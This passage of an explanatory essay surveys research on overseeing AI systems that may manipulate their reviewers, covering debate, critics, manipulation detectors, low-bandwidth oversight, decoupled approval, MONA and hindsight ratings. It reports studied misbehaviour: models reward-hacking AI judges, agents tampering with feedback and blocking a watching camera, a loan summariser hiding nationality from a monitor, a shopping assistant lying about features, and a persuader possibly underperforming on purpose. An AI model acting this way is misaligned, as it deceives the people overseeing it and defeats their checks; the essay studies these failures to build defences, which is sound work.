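- using logical fallacies, such as presenting only two options when there are more.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. They helped whichever side used them, whether that suspect was guilty or innocent. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the groups were too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

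The experiment's design limits how far this result generalizes. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict and moved none in the opposite direction, so the result applies to rhetoric selected for its effect. Only one side used the techniques in each debate. If both had, the effects might have partly cancelled out, although judges might also have given the evidence less weight. The researchers also told the models which techniques to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead models to use them.

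Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story had the same order in every version, so judges could also have done better in the first case because those two stories were easier than the other two.

Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but the gap may instead exist because better judges already look for it.

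### What debaters learn from the judge

Researchers can more easily study whether training teaches debaters to exploit a judge when the judge is another AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded according to the share of unfavourable verdicts.

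Without the critic, the model's rewards rose during training while its answers became less accurate, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, it stayed high as training continued, which would help a developer who has no ground truth and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

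These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. In early runs without a limit, the statements grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer adds such restrictions. They acknowledge that a word limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle point.

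A developer can set a word limit because the bias toward longer arguments is well known and easy to measure. That limit would not protect a judge who believes that a few days of ibuprofen is always harmless. Kenton's team could see that the judge was failing because they had the correct answers to the problems. Someone using debate where no ground truth exists would see that the critic had become very convincing, but could not tell that the judge was failing.

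### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting any bias, by presenting a long, complicated chain of reasoning for which the honest side can't produce a short rebuttal. The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with identifying this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020.

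Suppose the system that recommends ibuprofen supports its answer with a 200-step calculation of how the body processes the two drugs, and one step is wrong. The opposing system has good evidence that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If it picks a step at random, there is only a 1 in 200 chance that the judge will find an error there. If it says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest system could just as easily say the same about a sound calculation, so even a patient, unbiased judge can't tell the two cases apart.

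Theoretical work has tried to reduce what the honest side needs to do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest system can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. In 2025 they proposed prover-estimator debate as a response to obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the process repeats for that smaller claim.

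The estimator doesn't have to find the faulty step. If it thinks one of the 200 steps is wrong but doesn't know which, it can give each a probability of 99.5%. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is off, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the mistake is either. The guarantee requires a stability condition, roughly that the main conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

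Prover-estimator debate addresses an imbalance between the debaters. People still have to judge the small claims at the end, and the proof can't establish that they will do so without bias. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that more diverse juries might reduce this risk.

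### Oversight across a wider gap in ability

Debate's supporters hope that it will work even when the systems are far more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as that gap grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another:

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

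Researchers had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. They compared skill at each game with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, then estimated how well a model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. On that rating scale, the weaker player wins about 1 game in 11 at a 400-point gap. Where it helped, they allowed a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one.

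| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would succeed in 50% of debates, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. So although the estimate for debate is much higher than the others, it means that the judge had almost no useful influence on the result.

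In the debate data, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at winning debates. This more hopeful result suggests that improving the judge could help, though people can't upgrade themselves the way a developer can swap in a more capable model. All the overseers were AI models, so the percentages don't estimate how well people would do. They also come from simplified games in which the researchers instructed the models to deceive.

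### Critics without a full debate

A developer can keep only the most useful part of debate, an AI critic that points out possible flaws in an answer and leaves the decision to the reviewer. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were better critics.

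Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critic helps, using AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, free to agree, gave its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the judge saw only the proposer's case.

In three of the five combinations of models, the critic reduced the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points without making the judge reject many more correct solutions. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference. Those critics were about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little to add. The judges in those two combinations also checked the solutions much less often when a critic was present, and summarised the critic's objections instead of verifying them. Because these two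 problems occurred together, and in only two combinations, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Using critics would therefore take far fewer resources than holding full debates, at least when the judge can check a specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail.

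People may have the same problem as the judges that stopped checking. A reviewer who has learned that the critic is usually right has good reason to defer to it, just as she once deferred to the health adviser. Suppose the critic objects to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the reviewer rejects every answer it objects to. She approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.7. If she checks the objections and correctly dismisses three quarters of the mistaken ones while accepting all the sound ones, she approves 95% of right answers, and the ratio rises to 3.2. Checking objections doesn't change the 30% of wrong answers that the critic let through. She may even examine these less carefully than she would without a critic, because the lack of an objection looks like approval.

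A critic mainly makes up for a reviewer's limited knowledge and attention. If it points out that the warfarin reply ignores the risk of bleeding, the reviewer doesn't have to notice this herself. But the objection only helps if she takes it seriously, and she may not if she is already convinced that short-term use is safe.

### Training detectors for manipulation

Tom Davidson's *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) deals more directly with the reviewer's susceptibility to persuasion. Davidson proposes to find the techniques that work on people before a deployed system uses them:

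1. In a secure setting, researchers train a persuader to convince people of statements, some true and some false, for which the researchers have ground truth.
2. An analyser studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Researchers train narrower detectors to recognise these techniques, and people check a random sample of the results.
4. The persuader trains again, this time against people who have the detectors' help, until it stops finding new techniques.

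The developer never releases the persuader, but uses the detectors to warn judges during debates, monitor chatbots, and reduce the reward for manipulative answers during training. It then repeats the process for each new generation of AI.

Davidson distinguishes persuasion techniques that work about equally well for true and false claims from those that work much better for true ones. A detector could show a reviewer how strongly a technique indicates falsehood. If a technique is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones, a reviewer who was 90% confident in a claim should lower her confidence to 75% when the detector finds it. This gives her a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on whether the argument feels convincing. She still has to act on it, and the estimate is only as reliable as the sample of true and false claims used to produce it.

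Two experiments offer evidence on whether such warnings work. The warning labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* greatly reduced a manipulative adviser's influence. In Liu's detective debates, the 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a manipulative technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Neither experiment tested Davidson's full cycle, in which the persuader learns to get past the detector.

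Davidson expects the method to fail for superintelligent systems, and suspects that the most dangerous techniques may be specific to one situation or impossible for people to understand. For example, advice about code in an unfamiliar programming language might mislead a reviewer in a way that no earlier test had revealed. A persuader might also perform badly on purpose during the research, leaving the detectors unprepared for its full abilities. If the techniques leaked before the defences were ready, the research could cause harm.

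Some influence also leaves nothing in the text for a detector to find. Davidson's example is an AI system that never says anything positive about a group it aims to undermine. The health adviser could mislead patients by never mentioning bleeding, without using guilt, flattery or false authority. Researchers might find such an omission by analysing thousands of replies together. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that models can also persuade people while using few recognisable tactics.

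Rare manipulation is also hard to catch. Davidson suggests that people investigate 100 randomly chosen accusations of manipulation in depth and reward the AI systems according to what they find. If 1% of the cases involve real manipulation, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. At 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, even though a system that manipulated people at that rate would do so a thousand times in a million tasks.

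## Limiting what the overseer sees and what the system gains by influence

AI critics and manipulation detectors give the reviewer more to read. An organisation could instead show her much less, so that she never sees a manipulative argument in full. It could also change how it trains the system, so that the system gains nothing by influencing her.

### Why a group of careful people may not be safe

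In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano explains the case for restricting what overseers read. He imagines many copies of himself working together on a problem too large for any one of them. The copies stand for AI assistants that reason as he would. If each copy turns against the project at random on one day in a million, the others can contain the damage. But a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the work would convince ten just as well. Christiano calls such an input an "attack".

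Attacks are a common-cause failure, and a larger group is more likely to encounter one. If one piece of work in a million contains an attack by chance, a group that handles ten million pieces will almost certainly encounter one. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) adds that a copy corrupted by an attack, such as blackmail or a misleading philosophical argument, could then pass the attack on to others.

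Christiano hopes to achieve what he calls security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. His argument assumes that very simple questions can't contain an attack. If the group can keep breaking down complicated questions until every piece is that simple, no member ever reads anything that could corrupt her.

He measures a question's complexity by how unlikely someone would be to come up with it:

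complexity of a question = −log (probability of generating it at random)

"At random" here means that a well-meaning person picks questions by a broad mix of methods. Half the time, she takes another random question and picks one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. A smaller question therefore counts as simpler if it comes up in answering many larger ones. Suppose 100 equally likely questions from patients each break into 16 parts, and all of them include "Does warfarin interact with ibuprofen?" By Christiano's formula, that question is at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely to be picked as any of the 100. He expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

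### The low-bandwidth overseer

Saunders named the restricted reviewer the "low-bandwidth overseer." She may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, both in the original request and in anything other overseers send back to her. She can pass longer material along without looking at it. A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as she can in 15 minutes to a day.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 (100 million) questions would not contain an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. Saunders treats the numbers as sizes for the set of permitted inputs and converts them into amounts of text and image.

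| Possible inputs | Ordinary English text | Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | Greyscale pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 (probably safe) | about 10 words | 2 words | 6 |
| 10^30 (probably unsafe) | about 38 words | 7 words | 24 |

The warfarin adviser's central claim, "a few days of ibuprofen is fine if taken with food", has 11 words, so it already exceeds the smaller limit.

The lower number comes from a rough estimate of how many questions people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano guesses that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, a small team could check whether 100 million random questions are likely to include an attack. He would be surprised if a search on that scale found one that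 works on a careful overseer, but he reports no such search.

A finite set also allows a more thorough check. Saunders points out that the organisation could record the overseer's response to every permitted input and replace her with a lookup table. At 30 seconds per entry, 10^8 entries would take 400 people about a year, but 10^30 entries would be impossible. Inspectors could then look for harmful responses before the system goes into use, when no AI system is arguing with them. Random sampling is weaker than a full table, because a question that comes up on average once in 10^8 draws has only about a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 10^8.

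### Splitting the warfarin review

Suppose an organisation shows each reviewer at most ten words at a time. The reviewer in charge sees only labels that stand for the patient's message and the adviser's reply.

1. She receives the question "Is [reply] safe for [patient]?" She asks her colleagues which drugs [patient] takes and which drugs [reply] recommends.
2. The colleagues each see a few words of the texts. One reads "on warfarin since March" and sends back "warfarin". Another reads "few days of ibuprofen is fine" and sends back "ibuprofen".
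3. A fourth reviewer receives the two names, looks them up in a drug table and sends back "serious risk".
4. The reviewer in charge sees "serious risk" and rejects the reply.

No one sees the adviser's full, smooth explanation of why such warnings apply only to long-term use. A colleague may see the words "only with long-term use", but her job is to list drugs, so her list would be the same even if those words convinced her.

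This would help the misled reviewer, who had the table open but let the adviser talk her out of relying on it. It would do much less for the uninformed reviewer. The review worked because somebody thought to ask about pairs of drugs and supplied a reliable table. If everyone involved believes that a few days of ibuprofen can't hurt, the table will reflect that belief, and an inspector who shares it will approve the entry.

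### What splitting loses

An honest adviser might write, "Ibuprofen, which many people take for sore knees, is unsafe for you." A reviewer who sees only the first eight words could easily report that the reply recommends ibuprofen, and the organisation would reject a correct warning. Manipulation also often depends on context. A compliment in one message and an appeal to guilt three messages later may be manipulative only in combination, so a reviewer who sees too little of a conversation to be manipulated by it may also be unable to tell that it is manipulative.

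Some skills are lost when a task is split into parts. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the example of translation. A good translator can't explain every choice she makes, and she can use her skill only by reading the whole sentence. A group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate worse, and if the task is split finely enough, the group may do no better than suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the group can still reason well and learn to use outside experts safely.

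He was more optimistic about images. In remarks that Saunders quotes, he described a debate about a picture that narrows from "it's a cat" to the shape of an ear and then to a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He thought the honest side could win quite easily. A commenter objected that this works only when people can explain the difference between two categories. Most people can tell apart two acquaintances who look alike, but few could describe how.

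Splitting a task can also introduce errors. Overseers might divide the question "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user want?" and "What would best achieve that?", which seems natural. The second reviewer then treats a rough description of the user's wishes as complete, and nobody can notice what it left out. Christiano uses this example to show that a group can go wrong even when every member acts in good faith. Overseers would need to know which ways of dividing a task are dangerous, which he regarded as an important open problem. Thinking through these difficulties made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach.

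In later online discussions, one researcher doubted that systems built with low-bandwidth oversight could match the abilities of systems built without it. This researcher preferred to filter out strange inputs and let overseers read the rest. The questioner recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between low- and high-bandwidth oversight.

Another participant suggested a hybrid in which high-bandwidth overseers only design the low-bandwidth system. A critic replied that an attack on the designers could end up inside their design and then corrupt the people who inspect it. One answer was that a smaller group has fewer chances to encounter an attack. A group that handles 10^15 pieces of work might be large enough to produce the design and still be safe, even if one that handles 10^20 would not be safe.

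The same discussions raised the problem that an AI system can attack an overseer without planning to, because training can reward it for exploiting the overseer's mistakes, as RLHF does with raters' errors. Narrow inputs only partly address this, so several researchers have tried to change what training rewards.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. If training rewards high ratings, the assistant may learn to turn her into someone who gives high ratings. Their remedy separates what the assistant does from what the user judges:

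1. In each situation, the system picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. It asks the overseer how much she would approve of the other.
4. Training uses her answer to make the action she judged more or less likely. The action that the system carried out gets no credit for her answer.

A small example shows why decoupled approval can work. Suppose a reviewer would give an accurate reply 6 points and a flattering reply 4, but receiving flattery puts her in a good mood that adds 5 points to whatever she rates next. In ordinary training she rates the reply she has just received, so flattery scores 9 and accuracy 6. Under decoupled approval, the reply she rates doesn't depend on the one she received. If the system flatters her half the time, her good mood adds an average of 2.5 points to both kinds of reply. Accuracy then averages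 8.5 and flattery 6.5, so the true gap of 2 points remains.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the influence adds the same amount to every rating the reviewer might give in that situation. They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings because it excludes what they call self-aggrandising actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, an argument that short-term ibuprofen is safe makes the reviewer like the ibuprofen reply more without improving her opinion of anything else.

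Suppose such an argument adds 5 points only to ratings of the misleading reply. If the system makes the argument with probability p, the misleading reply averages 4 + 5p and the accurate one stays at 6. Training then favours the accurate reply when p is below 40% and the misleading one when p is higher. Decoupled approval could therefore stop a rare manipulation from spreading, but might entrench one that is already common. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method can tolerate self-aggrandising actions if they are unlikely enough at each step.

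The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its own score by pushing the blocks.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector noticed tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
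| Approval of the action it had just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the researchers replaced ordinary rewards with approval of single actions. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced it from 26% to 12%. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and manipulation detectors used as training signals may fail in a similar way.

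In this experiment, a program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval instead of a person, so the agent could corrupt the record of a judgment but not the judgment itself. The job would also be harder for people than for the program, because they would have to imagine the consequences of actions that nobody took.

### Rewarding each step only for itself

A system can also prepare the overseer in advance. The health adviser might begin by telling the reviewer that drug tables exaggerate, and recommend ibuprofen two messages later. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early message credit for the approval that the later one receives:

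ordinary value of a step = reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the last term. Their method is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer looks ahead and scores how useful each step seems for the rest of the task:

MONA value of a step = reward now + overseer's approval of the step

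She gives this approval without seeing what the step led to. Suppose she would give a neutral opening message 6 points and the misleading one 5. Her later ratings would be 5 after the neutral opening and 9 after the misleading one. Ordinary training adds the two scores and so favours the misleading opening by 14 to 11, while MONA counts only the first and favours the neutral one by 6 to 5.

David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast that the set-up for a later trick will often look odd to people, so they have no reason to reward it even if they don't recognise the trick. That is plausible for an agent that tampers with equipment, but the set-up for manipulation can look friendly and helpful. If the reviewer liked the misleading opening enough to give it 7 points, MONA would favour it too.

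Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.
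- In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. With MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

The loan summaries show how hard such influence can be to see. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the model described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably but wrote that the English applicant's needed "careful consideration", and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found nothing.

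In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The hidden signals returned because the summariser learned to influence that model, even though it had no part in the scheme. A human overseer could be influenced in the same way if she scores each step by finishing the task herself and seeing how well it goes, since the system then gains by nudging her. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

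MONA limits what the system can learn. In one game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have taught it. The researchers designed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

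A person's approval is also less accurate than the scores in the grid experiment, which the researchers computed from the behaviour they wanted. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced those scores with predictions from a simple model trained to distinguish intended behaviour from cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% in the original results with exact approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that has learned so little may not have learned to cheat either, so this is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with imperfect approval. More training may also reduce the loss of ability.

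MONA doesn't stop a single message from misleading the person who rates it, even with perfect approval scores for later steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that it cannot solve sycophancy, and that a system still gains by making a rater think its current action will turn out well. The warfarin reply fooled its reviewer in one message. Developers can make each step smaller, but even a single sentence can mislead a reviewer.

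### Rating the answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, address the single misleading answer. They argue that raters usually have to predict whether advice will work out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, removes the need to predict:

1. The model gives advice.
2. A real or simulated user acts on it.
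3. A second model simulates what happens next, without using the wording of the advice as evidence.
4. The rater sees the simulated outcome and then judges the advice.

In the main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely says that two models have it. In the new method, the rater learns that the television lacks 8K before she scores the assistant, so the lie no longer earns a good rating. Liang and colleagues show that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no reason to lie, as long as the assistant's words can't change the simulated facts.

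The researchers trained the assistants with AI models in place of human customers and raters, then tested the assistants on 200 people. Participants questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and participants rated the service again.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
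|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, although one harmed them on average and the other helped them. A developer relying on those ratings could not have told which assistant to release. This is strong evidence that it matters when people give their ratings, at least when shoppers can easily check whether they got what they wanted.

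The warfarin case is harder. If the simulator wrongly treats the two drugs as safe together, no simulated patient bleeds and the rater approves the bad advice. Rare harms can mislead the rater even when the simulator is right. Suppose that 2% of patients who follow the advice have a serious bleed and the rest have less knee pain. A rater who compares one simulated patient who took ibuprofen with one who didn't will prefer the ibuprofen advice 98% of the time. If she instead scored relief at +1 and a bleed at −100, the advice would average −1.02 and score worse than doing nothing. Hindsight training therefore needs feedback that records how bad an outcome is, or raters who see the whole range of outcomes.

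Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Simulating how advice changes someone's values would also be hard, and a person whose values have changed may be pleased with the result.

The hindsight method conflicts with MONA because it bases ratings on outcomes, which MONA keeps out of them. Farquhar and colleagues grant that hindsight is meant to deal with sycophancy in a single step, but warn that it can bring back the multi-step tricks seen in their loan experiment. They would rather keep approval free of outcomes and use other methods, such as scalable oversight, against single misleading answers. Hindsight seems the better choice for short consultations with a result that the system can't fake. Their warning matters more for an agent that works for days and can alter the records of its own success.

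### Influence that training did not reward

Decoupled approval, MONA, hindsight ratings and Shapira's penalty on agreement all work by changing incentives. But a system can influence people even when this stage of training gives it no incentive to. It may have picked up persuasive habits from its pretraining text, and a long run of correct answers makes reviewers defer to it, whatever it was rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a settled "character" might also pursue tricks that its training never encouraged.

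A mistake in their loan experiment shows how much a model's earlier habits can matter. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality openly. Ordinary training still taught it to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, so the penalty for open mentions can't have taught it to be covert. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

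Developers can also bring the incentive back after training. Suppose a company trains ten versions of the health adviser with MONA, shows them all to its reviewers and releases the one they like best. If the versions differ in persuasiveness, this choice favours the most persuasive, even though training never rewarded any of them for persuading people over several steps. To avoid this, the company would need another way to choose.

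## Checks that do not depend on persuading a reviewer

A company choosing among ten versions of the health adviser can compare them without asking reviewers which one they like. It can give every version the same medication questions, which pharmacists have already answered, and count the dangerous replies. A dangerous reply counts the same however charmingly it is worded. The check still relies on the pharmacists' judgment, but they gave it before the adviser had written anything that could influence them.

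### Planting cases with known answers

The company can test its reviewers in a similar way. It mixes replies that it knows are bad into their ordinary work, unmarked, and counts how many they approve. If they approve 60 of 200, the estimated false approval rate is 30%. The margin of error depends on the estimated rate p and the number of planted replies n:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

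Here the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate for replies of this kind is probably between 24% and 36%. The company also needs to plant good replies, because a reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly on the bad ones. If reviewers approve 180 of 200 good replies, they are about 3.0 times as likely to approve a good reply as a bad one, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 3.7. Results for one person are much less precise. A reviewer who approves 6 of 20 bad replies also has a rate of 30%, but the margin is about 20 percentage points.

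Airports already test their security officers like this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's belongings. Real threats are so rare that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. At many airports, European Union rules require officers who find too few of the false threats to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

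At the European airport in the study, officers found 88% of the false threats, a false approval rate of 12%. But that figure depends on how realistic the images are. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600, they judged about 34% of the airport's false threats to be badly placed or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. If officers caught all the unrealistic threats, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, a false approval rate of about 18%. Officers might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Reviewers of AI outputs could likewise learn to recognise the style of whoever writes the planted replies.

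A false approval rate also depends on how the system presents its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time. The rate was 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% for those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so some of the difference may come from the cases. Still, a company that redesigns its review screen should repeat the test.

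A more basic limitation of planted cases is that somebody must already have recognised them as bad. Suppose 80% of an adviser's manipulative replies use techniques the company knows about, and reviewers approve 30% of those. The rest use a technique nobody has identified, and reviewers approve 90% of them. Reviewers therefore approve 42% of all the manipulative replies, but the test gives 30% because it includes only known techniques. Planting 20,000 replies instead of 200 would shrink the margin of error to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be about 12 points too low.

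The familiar techniques may also be the less important ones. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, people whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change. These are only correlations, but a test made up mostly of appeals to guilt could measure how well reviewers catch tactics that hardly work. The company can improve its test by adding replies that it approved and later linked to harm, such as a patient's bleed. The test would then include some of the mistakes that every reviewer missed, though only those whose harm was later discovered.

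### Comparing people who did and did not use a system

Randomised measurement can detect influence even when nobody knows which technique is responsible. Researchers randomly decide who uses a system, then ask everyone the same questions or observe the same decision:

estimated influence = average result with the system − average result without it

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a later difference too large for chance is evidence that the system caused it. Participants don't have to notice the influence, and reviewers don't have to find it in a transcript. Jakesch and colleagues used this method to show that an opinionated writing assistant changed people's views. *Reactive Writers* reports that writers often don't notice this effect.

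Small effects require large groups. To have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a simple comparison, researchers need roughly:

people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, like that of the single persuasive conversation in Velez's experiment, requires about 120 people per group. Detecting the effect of 0.034 from eight weeks of covert persuasion would require about 14,000 per group, although measuring opinions beforehand can reduce that number. A company with millions of users could run a test of that size.

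An average can also hide influence. If a sycophantic chatbot makes supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed by the same amount, the average doesn't change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* therefore counted people whose existing view became stronger separately from those who switched sides. It also offered participants choices that appeared to cost money, such as giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a food supplement.

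The comparison group matters too. In that study, people who didn't talk to the AI read cards that also favoured one side. In the financial experiments, the AI changed more minds than the cards did. In the health experiments, a model with a covert goal but no instructions to use manipulative tactics strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The model may still have influenced people, because the health cards, which took the form of focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Results in one field did not predict results in another, so a reassuring trial of a financial adviser is weak evidence about a health adviser.

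People still have to decide what to measure and whether a change is bad. An adviser that clearly explains the risk of bleeding should change some patients' decisions. Costello's team dealt with this by having a model argue for and against the same claims, but that requires knowing which claims are true. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. The DeepMind researchers who ran the manipulation study considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they used invented supplements. Nobody could run a trial that gave warfarin patients dangerous advice to see who followed it.

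A company can also randomly assign half of its reviewers to see only the adviser's recommendation, and the other half to see the full reply. If those who see the full reply approve more of the planted errors, the reply's wording is misleading them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer program can almost completely replace a reviewer's impression of a proof. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough for software to check whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a confident tone or a famous author makes no difference. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, took up this kind of checking because he worried that human proofs were incomplete and incorrect, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*.

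In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written, Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post, explains it by comparing two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

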